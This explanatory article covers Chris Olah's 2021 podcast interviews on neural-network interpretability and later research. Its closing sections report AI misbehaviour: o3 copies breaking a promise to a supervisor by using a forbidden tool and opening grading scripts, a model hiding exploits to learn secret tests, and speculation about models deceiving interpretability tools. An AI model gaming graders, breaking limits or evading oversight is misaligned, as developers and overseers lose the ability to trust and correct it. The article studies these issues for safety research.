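# Chris Olah's two 80,000 Hours Podcast interviews of 2021

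## The two episodes and what Olah means by interpretability

In August 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released two long interviews with Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. The host was Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. Episode 107, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, came out on 4 August and covers Olah's technical work, how it might make AI safer, and Anthropic, then a new company. Episode 108, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, followed on 11 August and covers Olah's route into research and how to explain difficult ideas.

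Olah and Wiblin talked over several sessions, and the producer, Keiran Harris, cut pieces of them together, audibly in places. Some of the sessions were at least two months apart, so the results Olah calls "recent" depend on when he was speaking. At one point in episode 107, Wiblin says an article on multimodal neurons (parts of an image model that respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and written words) came out "a couple of weeks ago". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) was published on 4 March, so that session probably took place in the second half of March. Elsewhere Wiblin treats the public launch of Anthropic as very fresh news, and Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round on 28 May. Episode 108, though released second, seems to contain the earliest recording, because Olah jokes there about this being his "first podcast ever" and Wiblin's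 introduction mentions a new AI lab without naming it.

By then Olah had spent about five years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and had later founded and led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped several colleagues start Anthropic.

Olah counted 17 people at Anthropic, which was based in San Francisco, had no office yet, and did research without selling anything. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that writes a mission into its charter and may put that mission ahead of returns to shareholders. Wiblin asked whether ordinary corporations already have much the same freedom in court. Olah answered that they would find it very difficult to use in practice, and that the public benefit form guarantees it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who, in Olah's words, "cares a lot about AI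 safety", led the first round of investment, which raised $124 million. Olah described the other backers as individuals rather than venture capital firms. That nearly matches the list Anthropic published, which named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and one organisation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. By its second round, Anthropic had around 40 people and an office.

### Programs that nobody wrote

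Both interviews turn on one odd fact about neural networks, and the oddity only comes through with a rough idea of how they work.

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. The name comes from the brain, but a neuron in this sense is only a small calculation. It takes the numbers that the neurons in the layer before it have produced, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. In the image networks that Olah studied, it then replaces any negative total with zero. If the incoming numbers are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the neuron's own number is

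max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant. Take a neuron with two inputs, 3 and 2, with weights of 1 and −1, and with b at zero. Its number is 1. Change the second weight to −2 and the total falls to −1, so the neuron gives zero. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its number is high. A positive weight means that one neuron's firing pushes another towards firing, and a negative weight holds it back. The last layer's numbers are the answer, for instance a score for each label the network might attach to the photograph.

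Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In episode 108, Wiblin explains that in training the computer tries the task and fails, works out which slight changes to the weights would have helped, makes them, and tries again until it succeeds. In episode 107, he says that learning determines which neurons connect to which, and Olah corrects him. Engineers usually set the connections beforehand, and training changes the weights on them. A connection the network doesn't need ends up with a weight near zero, which has much the same effect as no connection. Olah calls the correction a nitpick, but it helps researchers see where to look. Whatever the network has learned from its examples must be in numbers like these weights, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them all.

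People can read them without understanding them. No one knows how to write a program by hand that recognises what is in a photograph or translates text well. People tried for years, and their programs did much worse than the ones that training produces. Olah remarks in the second episode that in most fields one would expect building a machine that builds the solution to be harder than building the solution itself. Here it is easier, but the people who run the training cannot say how the result does its job. Olah imagines an alien organism landing on Earth with these abilities, or someone finding a program on the internet in 2012 that could do all this. Biologists would fight for access to the organism, and programmers would race to take the program apart. Olah thinks trained networks deserve the same scrutiny, partly for safety and partly out of curiosity, and admits to having been preoccupied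 with how they work since the age of 19.

### What the word covers

Olah concedes that people argue about what interpretability is. He defines it by the question he wants answered, which is how these systems accomplish their tasks and what is going on inside them. He is looking for a mechanism, an account of what each part does and how the parts together produce the behaviour. He therefore uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in episode 107, while noting that some people would say "transparency". He likens neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. Someone who has the instructions of an unknown program but no notes must find out what each variable stores before they can understand the instructions.

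Interpretability is a different activity from testing. Engineers test networks on collections of examples and on cases that worry them, and Olah doesn't object to this. But tests cover only the cases that someone collected or thought to try. Two networks can give the same answers on every test photograph while relying on different things in the pictures, and then disagree on an unusual one. Olah worries about systems that do the right thing for the wrong reasons, because they would also do well on tests. Testing still had an advantage in 2021, because it exercised the whole network, while Olah could explain only small pieces of one.

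Saliency maps come closer to what he wants. They highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer, so the map for a photograph labelled "dog" might highlight the head. But they don't show what the network did with the head. Olah adds that "mattered most" is hard to define. If a network only multiplied and added, each pixel's share of the answer would be its value times its weight, and the shares would sum to the total. In real networks, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and there is no single correct way to divide up the credit. Olah suggests it may make more sense to ask whether saliency maps help the people who use them.

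He is also wary when researchers who look inside networks guess what is there and then search for it. In much work on language models, researchers picked a property that linguists consider important and checked whether they could predict it from the numbers at various points in the model. A positive result is informative, but the method can't find anything that nobody thought to look for. Olah's example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. About 5% of its last layer turned out to deal with geography, which he says he would not have guessed "in a hundred years". He would rather start with an individual neuron and work out what it responds to. He says this with some modesty, having only just begun to work on language models himself, and is glad that other people are trying other approaches. Starting with the neuron doesn't eliminate expectations either, because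 a person still has to interpret what makes it fire and can get that wrong.

### What would count as understanding

Researchers in 2021 did not agree on how to tell whether the name is right, and some outsiders doubted that there was anything to know. Years earlier, a colleague whom Olah respected had told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah thinks this is harsher than the usual view, but he suspects the doubters have noticed that researchers haven't settled what they mean by understanding a network.

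He describes two proposals, each borrowed from a neighbouring discipline. People with a machine learning background tend to want a metric for how interpretable something is. Metrics let people compare two methods without trusting either inventor, and much of machine learning has advanced that way, but someone must first decide which number measures understanding, and that was the point in dispute. People from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, prefer to run user studies. They show participants an explanation and ask whether it was useful, or measure whether the participants then predict the model's answers better. This ties the research to a practical benefit, but an explanation can help people with the examples in the study and still be false about what the network does.

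Olah calls both of these valid but prefers to treat interpretability as an empirical science, something like the biology of neural networks. Researchers then ask whether a statement about the network is true, and the statement has to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the article Wiblin relied on most for the technical questions, includes a worked example. It claims that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, each at its own angle, and gives seven kinds of evidence. When the researchers had a computer adjust an image to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, the result was curves. The photographs that made the neuron fire most also contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves made the neurons fire when drawn near the right angle, but straight lines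 and sharp corners did not make them fire strongly. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually fired less and the neuron for the next angle took over. The other three arguments rest on the weights. The weights leading into the neurons form a readable procedure for finding curves, and later neurons use the results to build circles and spirals. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their own understanding, the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

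Nearly all of these checks could have failed. If a neuron had fired just as hard at a straight line, that would have refuted the claim. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out something else making the neurons fire on rare occasions. The checks give a fair amount of support to a modest claim about a few neurons, which also shows how much work the standard requires. Wiblin asks whether we should also care if a finding helps predict anything that matters, since a true finding may not. Olah is betting that small statements that are certainly true make a better foundation than large ones that may not be.

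Later researchers turned the standard into formal tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) examined six published circuits, which are groups of connected parts inside a model that are each supposed to carry out one task. The tests measure how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour on its own, whether the behaviour is located in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Olah wanted claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, and these results show that such claims can fail, at least in part. The results also soften the opposition between metrics and falsifiable claims, because researchers can measure how well a definite claim about a mechanism holds.

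Olah explains the quarrel using Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and he credits the explanation to the researcher Tom McGrath. Kuhn describes how a mature science works within a paradigm, meaning that its practitioners agree on which questions matter, how to answer them, and what a valid answer looks like. Researchers in a young field have no such agreement. They talk past one another and rely on the standards of established disciplines, as interpretability researchers did with machine learning and human-computer interaction. Olah mentions early research on electricity, where some people concentrated on how charges repel and others on currents, and he believes the second group won. He reads Kuhn as saying that the choice of which phenomena to study is more central to a paradigm than any particular theory about them. In his own approach, the phenomena are features,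 which are the properties of the input that a network represents, and the connections between features.

The comparison is useful for describing the field's condition but not for predicting its future, because a field about to find its paradigm looks much like one that never will. Olah himself leaves open that interpretability might split into several fields instead. The question was still open four years later, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, listed both conceptual and practical improvements that the field's methods still needed.

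Olah's papers also look strange to many colleagues, which is part of the same disagreement. They are full of pictures, where a machine learning paper normally has line plots of a few summary statistics such as accuracy. He defends the pictures with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have practically the same averages, spread and best-fitting straight line, but they look different when plotted. One is a loose cloud around the line, one is a smooth curve, one is a perfect line with a single stray point, and one is a vertical stack with a lone point far off to the side. A network contains vastly more structure than any of these sets, and Olah thinks that reducing it to one number loses almost everything important. He points out that the first person to see cells through a microscope had a qualitative result, and a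 very important one. Similarly, nobody could build an engine from five numbers about a car, though figures such as horsepower and fuel consumption are worth knowing.

Pictures can mislead as well, so *Zoom In* also uses artificial curves and handmade weights, because a striking image proves little by itself. In 80,000 Hours' first episode, Olah objects most to people who reduce a network to a number before they have any idea what is going on inside it. He accepts that summary numbers can be useful, and in the same episode he speaks enthusiastically about scaling laws, the regular relations between the size of a network and its overall error. He calls that view "almost the opposite" of his own work, because it explains so much with a handful of variables.

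## Features, circuits and universality, and whether the method scales

The features Olah describes usually belong to single neurons, such as one that responds to a curve, a line or a change of colour, though he says a feature sometimes belongs to a combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Olah compares a neural network to a computer program, with neurons as the variables and weights as the instructions. In this comparison, a circuit is a fragment of the program that computes later features from earlier ones.

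Olah points out that researchers often looked at the weights in a network's first layer but almost never at those in other layers. First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Weights in later layers are harder to interpret because they only connect neurons to other neurons, and it isn't obvious what those neurons represent.

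### Pictures as names

The obvious way to name a neuron is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that make it fire. Olah does this too, but he relies heavily on feature visualization, which makes an image from scratch. The computer starts with random noise, feeds it to the trained network and records the neuron's number. For every colour value in the image, it works out how much a slight increase would raise or lower that number. It changes all the values a little in the direction that raises it, then does the same with the new image, over and over. If x is the list of colour values, a(x) the neuron's number and η a small step size, each round replaces x with

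x + η∇a(x),

where ∇a(x), the gradient, is the list of those effects. Training uses similar calculus to change the weights. Here the weights stay as they are and the image changes.

In this bare form the procedure mostly fails. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) tried it on a network's output for "bell pepper" and got what they call a "rubbish example". *Feature Visualization* (2017), which Olah co-wrote, describes the usual result as noise and fine patterns that make the neuron fire strongly but don't occur in real photographs. The remedies it lists include penalising very fine detail, and shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at random before each step so that only sturdier patterns build up. Researchers can also use a second model to keep the image close to a real photograph, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study.

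The technique is worth this trouble because in photographs, whatever makes a neuron fire appears alongside things that don't. A neuron that fires at pictures of boats may be responding to the hulls or to the water that usually surrounds them. Olah says that everything in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire. But a single optimised image can still mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The neuron also fired at a photograph of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

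Wiblin asks why the pictures look psychedelic. Olah's main answer is that the procedure finds the most extreme stimulus, so it pushes colours to extremes as well. Many line and curve detectors also fire more when the two sides of the line differ in colour, whichever colours they are. Engineers often shift the hues of training images at random, which makes a network less sensitive to particular colours. Olah can often tell from the pictures how much they did this.

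Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested how reliable such images are. They first added units to InceptionV1, one of which could distinguish photographs from half-finished visualizations 99.49% of the time. The altered neuron behaved normally on photographs but copied a decoy on visualizations. This let them make the visualization show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

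Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, and this result matters more here because nobody had sabotaged the networks that Olah studied. They compared photographs of a class, such as crocodiles, with the visualization for the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the photographs and the visualization activated the network about as differently as photographs of unrelated things do. They also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, visualizations cannot reliably predict what a neuron will do. These results rule out treating a visualization as an explanation by itself, though Geirhos and colleagues do not call the technique a dead end.

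In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares feature visualizations to variable names. A picture of a car is a better label for a neuron than "4c:447", and it is some evidence of what the neuron detects, but anyone who wants to be confident has to investigate the neuron in detail. The case for the curve detectors also rested on photographs, drawn curves and weights, and most of it would hold without the visualizations.

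### Dog heads and curves

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and much of the network deals with dogs. Olah's favourite circuit, which he calls "really beautiful", detects dogs' heads. *Zoom In* traces it across four layers. One pathway responds to heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway responds to heads facing right. At each stage, negative weights run between the two, so strong evidence for one direction suppresses the other. Finally, both pathways feed neurons that fire for a dog's head facing either way.

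A toy version with one number for each direction makes the arithmetic visible. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. The next layer computes

L = max(0, l − r) and R = max(0, r − l),

and the last neuron adds L and R. If l is 5 and r is 1, the result is 4, and swapping the two values gives 4 again. If both are 5, as they might be for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, the result is 0. The real circuit is messier, and some connections bypass the two pathways, but it has something of this either-or character. It surprised Olah and colleagues that training had produced it, since a network could detect dogs passably by responding to the jumble.

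Networks of this kind apply the same neuron at every place in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The neuron for a head with a neck has positive weights from the head detector only on the side where the head should be. When Olah's group removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

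Olah and his colleagues went furthest in proving how the curve circuit works. Its early layers detect edges, the next ones build lines and rough curves, and those feed the full curve detectors. The weights between a rough curve detector and a full one at the same angle form a curve when laid out as a grid. At each point along that curve, a rough curve running in the right direction raises the full detector's activation, and one in the opposite orientation lowers it.

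The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, but they repeat. The ten curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, and the weights that build them rotate as well. Researchers call this equivariance. Someone who understands one copy understands the others, and the earlier layers have the same symmetry, so Olah estimates that the number of weights to explain falls by a factor of 50, to the equivalent of about 1,000. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked the idea by training a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It was a very poor classifier, but it developed curve detectors, boundary detectors and fur detectors much like the ones in InceptionV1.

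The handmade curve detectors in *Zoom In* came from a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program followed the researchers' account of how curve detection works instead of copying the original weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the artificial neurons' responses approximated the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and angles. The explanation was therefore good enough to build curve detectors from, and few explanations of neural networks had passed such a hard test. It was still incomplete, because the handmade version coped less well with colours and textures, and *Zoom In* reports many small weights whose role nobody had worked out.

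### The same parts in other networks, and in brains

Studying the features and circuits of one network would be of limited use if every network were different inside. Olah compares his work to anatomy, which would be less interesting if no two species shared organs such as the heart. The weak form of the universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar tasks form the same features and circuits, and the strong form extends this claim to brains.

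In support of the weak form, Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks of different designs. Wiblin suspects that the training pictures might explain this, since many show cats and dogs. Olah replies that networks trained on buildings and scenes, without pets, form many of the same early features. The later layers differ, and the scene networks have neurons for the angle from which a camera sees a building. *Zoom In* calls its own evidence anecdotal. A fur detector and a dog detector can fire at the same photographs, so a proper test also has to compare the neurons' weights.

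High-low frequency detectors are a better test of the strong form than curve detectors, because neuroscientists already believed that brains detect curves. These neurons fire when one side of their patch of the image has fine texture and the other is smooth, as when a sharp object is in front of a blurred background. Olah had never heard of anyone predicting them. They appeared in the same four networks, and *Zoom In* says that later finding such a feature in an animal would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

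Something close to that happened in 2023, when Zhiwei Ding and colleagues described neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to a texture in the other, wherever its stripes or spots fall. The border between the two parts tended to line up with object boundaries where fine detail met coarse. This isn't an exact match, and it concerns an early stage of vision, where universality was always most plausible. But it is the kind of evidence needed to support the hypothesis, and the study could easily have failed to find it.

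### What turned up in CLIP

The other evidence about brains came from CLIP, the model trained on captioned images. Its early layers resembled those of other image networks, and the multimodal neurons were near the end. One fires at the colour yellow and at the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another fires at photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and at his name. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people, including a famous one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

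Some of the neurons respond to very loosely defined subjects. A "morning" neuron responds to alarm clocks and pancakes, and a "mental health" neuron responds to anxious faces, the names of medicines and the word "depression". Olah is tempted to say that these neurons represent concepts, but hesitates because the word is contentious. He guesses that so much of the last layer deals with geography because recognising places helps a model predict captions. Where a picture comes from changes what people write about it, and a caption from Canada is more likely to mention maple syrup.

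CLIP also had neurons for nearly every trait that US law protects from discrimination, including religion, age, pregnancy and disability. Machine learning researchers were already watching for bias by race and gender. Olah thinks these neurons are a reason to also watch for discrimination against other groups, such as parents or people with mental illness. A neuron for pregnancy doesn't show that the model treats pregnant people differently, and he doesn't want engineers to simply remove such neurons. He gives the example of a neuron that responds to slurs and pornography. A model may need that neuron to pair an offensive image with a caption that rebuts it.

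The best-known result was that CLIP labels a photograph of an apple as an iPod if the apple has a note reading "iPod" stuck to it. Olah thought people were exaggerating the danger and expected a fairly easy fix. CLIP had to choose from a list of captions, and the picture contained both an apple and the word. When people offered it fuller captions, the trick worked much less often. Olah likes that researchers had looked inside the model and seen the same neurons respond to objects and written words, which let them predict behaviour that anyone could test with a handwritten note.

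A listener had asked whether such findings should make us worry more that neural networks could suffer. Olah says he isn't qualified to judge, but calls it "a pretty serious concern". Olah, a vegan, thinks factory farming persists partly because people don't see it. A suffering network would be even easier to overlook, since it would run on a server with no outward sign of distress, and someone could make many copies of it with a few keystrokes. He regards multimodal neurons as "a little bit of a red flag", because scientists had previously seen them only in humans, and he wishes each such discovery prompted a systematic review. Wiblin objects that an image model has nothing resembling a desire, and suggests that suffering might require a system that acts more like an agent. Olah doubts that the line falls at reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, though many people draw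 it there. If a network learned the same behaviour by imitation, he would think it about as likely to suffer.

There is little evidence about whether models feel anything. Finding a neuron that connects a face with a name helps explain how a model stores information, but it isn't direct evidence about feelings. Olah's request for regular reviews doesn't depend on answering that question.

### From 50,000 weights to 175 billion

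Olah says scale is the objection that scares him most. The largest circuit his group had carefully understood, the curve circuit, had 50,000 weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah calls himself optimistic, but says this may only mean that he puts the chance of success above 50%, and that he is probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

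Part of Olah's hope was that larger models would be easier to interpret. He argues that a stronger network has room for cleaner features, whereas a weak one muddles things together. He cites work by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. But *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes a large experiment with human participants on nine vision networks, which found that neither a larger model nor a larger dataset improved interpretability. The newest models even seemed less interpretable than older ones. The experiment didn't cover language models or circuits, but it leaves little reason to expect that scale alone will make models easier to interpret.

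Another hope for scaling the method was recurring patterns, which Olah calls motifs, and symmetry was the best of them. It gave an impressive 50-fold saving, but the same saving on GPT-3 would still leave a 70,000-fold gap. The saving also depended on a rotated curve still being a curve, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in text.

He puts more weight on larger structures. A doctor who knows that the trouble is in the heart needn't examine the foot, and a researcher worried about manipulation might likewise study only the part of a model that handles social reasoning. Networks have some organisation of this kind. Voss and colleagues' 2021 article *Branch Specialization*, as summarised in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, found all 30 curve-related features of one InceptionV1 layer in one of its four branches. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep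 neural networks* reports that a median of 5% of a network's connections was enough to keep 85% of its performance on a given category of object. But the circuits for different categories shared anything from under 1% to over 99% of their parts, so different categories sometimes depend on mostly the same parts.

As a last resort, society could pay people to do the work. Olah imagines 1,000 people auditing an important model, and Wiblin suggests 100,000. Olah considers automation a good fallback, but he would prefer humans to do the understanding, and he worries about building one immature idea on another. Early results justified some of that caution. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model, and most of the explanations scored poorly.

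### Several meanings in one neuron

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, turned out to be a bigger problem than the number of weights. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah also worries about features "between the neurons", spread so thinly that someone inspecting one neuron at a time would miss them. Goh's team may have seen an example in CLIP, which could often recognise a photograph of San Francisco even though they found no neuron for the city.

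Olah says in the interview that nobody knows why this happens. *Zoom In* had already proposed a possible explanation, called superposition. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars and little else. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually separate the two features, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

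Geometry allows a lot of this packing. Two neurons give a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but five features can share it as arrows 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along its own arrow gives 1, and measuring along a neighbour's gives about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the right feature. The scheme breaks down when two features are active together, because an idle feature between them then seems active, so it suits features that rarely occur. Olah reports in his 2023 talk that small artificial networks do learn to fit five rare features into two dimensions. He also says that language models show much more superposition than vision models, and that the value of his kind of research for safety will largely "rise and fall" on solving superposition.

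The main attempt so far uses sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that try to undo the packing. An autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and turns them into a longer list of feature values, f = max(0, Wx + b). From that list it reconstructs the activations as x̂ = Vf + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second keeps most of the features at zero. With luck, each remaining feature means one thing. Gorton (2024) took the method back to InceptionV1, using a list eight times as long as the number of neurons in the layer with the curve detectors. Some neurons that had made no sense turned out to help represent features that did, and the method found further curve detectors at angles the known ones had missed. On the network that Olah knew best, then, it recovered things that looking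 at single neurons had not.

It is harder to say whether the method finds the network's real parts. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that they had found interpretable features in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but no clear sign that these were more than clusters of similar images. That April, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues described a better way to train autoencoders, but noted that they had aimed only at a lower training error, which isn't the ultimate goal. Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer makes a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that crosses many layers needs many autoencoders, and the losses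 may add up.

Anthropic's researchers went on to trace whole circuits anyway. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, traced how features led to one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This was the same kind of test as removing the right-facing dog, but on a system that millions of people were using. However, the researchers traced one prompt at a time, and they estimated that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

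## Why understanding networks might make AI safer, and why Anthropic trains large models

Olah wants to use explanations to tell whether an AI system is safe, and explaining one prompt in four is still far from enough for that. In episode 107 he declines to offer a theory of how AI might go wrong. He says he has misjudged machine learning so often that he distrusts abstract reasoning about its dangers and would rather study real systems. He does argue for looking inside them, and the premises of his argument are independent of one another.

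Olah's argument starts from the limits of testing. Engineers can write tests for dangers they have identified, but he wants to find the ones nobody has identified yet. He mentions distributional shift, in which a network receives inputs unlike its training examples, but finds the term too mild for his concern. He worries that a capable system might pursue something other than what its makers wanted. He saw a small example in the language models of 2021, which would answer a question wrongly even though they answered it correctly when it was phrased another way. Olah first calls this lying, then decides that "bullshit" is more accurate.

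His next premise, which was speculation in 2021, is that a system can behave well for a bad reason. It might look helpful because it is "just trying to get reward". In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A helpful model and a reward-seeking one act alike as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developer wants.

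Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the two apart. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They had a language model write thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set swaps the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If R₁ is the share of comprehensions from the copy whose grader likes them, and R₂ the share from the other copy, the measure is

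R₁ − R₂.

A model that follows only the grader scores 1, one that follows only the users scores −1, and one that keeps to its own habits scores 0. Telling a model what the grader wants is less reliable, because the model may recognise the statement as a test. Documents about a single authority didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must favour them too.

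Højmark and colleagues applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. In the most striking case, from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could not finish its task without it. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% if they described it as rewarding honesty. An early copy did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

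This run had no safety training, so the numbers don't apply to the o3 that the public used, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried. Even so, this is close to the failure Olah described. It also complicates his argument, because they measured it without examining the model's neurons, by altering what the model had learned about its grader and observing its behavior. But they had to suspect beforehand that the grader mattered, so their result doesn't weaken Olah's case for looking inside a model to find motives that nobody suspects.

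Later findings fit another of his guesses. He told Wiblin that Anthropic wanted to confine its code-writing models securely because one might look for a security hole to get itself extra reward, a possibility he called "very speculative". Højmark and colleagues report that copies of o3 opened the grading scripts in their test environments. They also cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

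The last premise is that large models can change abruptly. Scaling laws seem to point the other way. If N is the size of a model and L its overall error, the law has the form

L = aN^(−k),

where a and k are constants. Making the model ten times larger always multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−k), which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Olah points out that particular skills, such as arithmetic, don't follow the line. They can appear suddenly, and he suspects that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. Some of the suddenness may come from the marking. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time, and at 95% per digit that becomes 60%. But anyone who relies on the whole answer, or fears it, still faces a sudden change.

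Olah hoped for scaling laws for safety, an idea he credits to Jared Kaplan, a pioneer of scaling research. Such laws might use a model's size and the amount of human feedback it received to predict whether it would do what people wanted. Researchers could then judge the safety of models too large to build yet. No such law has resolved whether larger models will be safe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

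### How much understanding would be enough

These premises show that ordinary testing is not enough, but they leave open whether interpretability can catch what testing misses. Olah responds by describing several degrees to which interpretability could succeed.

In the best case, people would understand everything inside a very powerful system and could see that it wasn't lying to or manipulating them. They might also have what Olah calls microscope AI, a name his colleague Nick Cammarata coined. They would train a network on some subject and then study the network to learn what it had picked up. People usually imagine advanced AI instead as an agent, which acts, or an oracle, which gives advice. Olah says he has already learned "silly things" by studying networks this way, such as how to classify dogs. He admits a microscope would be harder to build than an agent and probably less competitive.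 The idea appeals to him partly for aesthetic reasons, because he finds something sad in a future where people live happily in a world they don't understand.

If researchers can't fully understand a model, they might still understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is manipulating someone. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time. Olah compares this to a mulligan, a free second shot in casual golf, because developers could discard the bad system and train another. Even if researchers couldn't count on catching problems in the final system, the problems they found in earlier, weaker systems would help society judge the risk.

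Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had set out Olah's thinking two years earlier, after long exchanges with him, and warned readers that it was an interpretation. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) ranks the uses of interpretability by importance, with the mulligan first and microscopes last, so the mulligan was Olah's main bet, though it sounds like a fallback in the interview. Hubinger also describes two uses that are missing from the interview's scale. Engineers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately, and might then notice how much they had been taking on trust. Someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one. Developers could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as a teacher asks pupils to show their working, but Olah and his co-authors had warned that a model might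 then learn to look good in the tool. Hubinger adds that the mulligan depends on the AI not actively deceiving the tools, a condition Olah leaves out of the interview.

Wiblin objects that catching 80% of the problems is little comfort if AI improves so fast that one missed problem is a catastrophe. Olah replies that he still aspires to catch them all. He adds that unless progress is extremely fast, examples of problems in weaker systems would help, because it is hard to coordinate people around a "completely abstract problem". By this argument, interpretability is useful as a source of warnings, but partial detection would not make the final system safe.

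A listener asked whether a superintelligent system might think in ways that people can't follow. Olah answered by citing a talk in which the designer Bret Victor responded to the mathematician Richard Hamming's suggestion that there may be thoughts we cannot think, just as there are sounds we cannot hear. Victor replied that we know about those sounds because we built instruments that turn them into something we can see. The analogy is attractive but incomplete, because the people who built oscilloscopes knew what a sound wave was, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for an alien concept.

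Olah also gives a more cautious answer. He pictures networks becoming easier to understand as they grow more capable and their concepts get clearer, then harder somewhere beyond human ability, as their concepts become alien. Understanding systems up to that point, or slightly past it, would already be a big gain for safety. The experiment on nine vision networks counted against the hope that networks at first become easier to understand as they improve.

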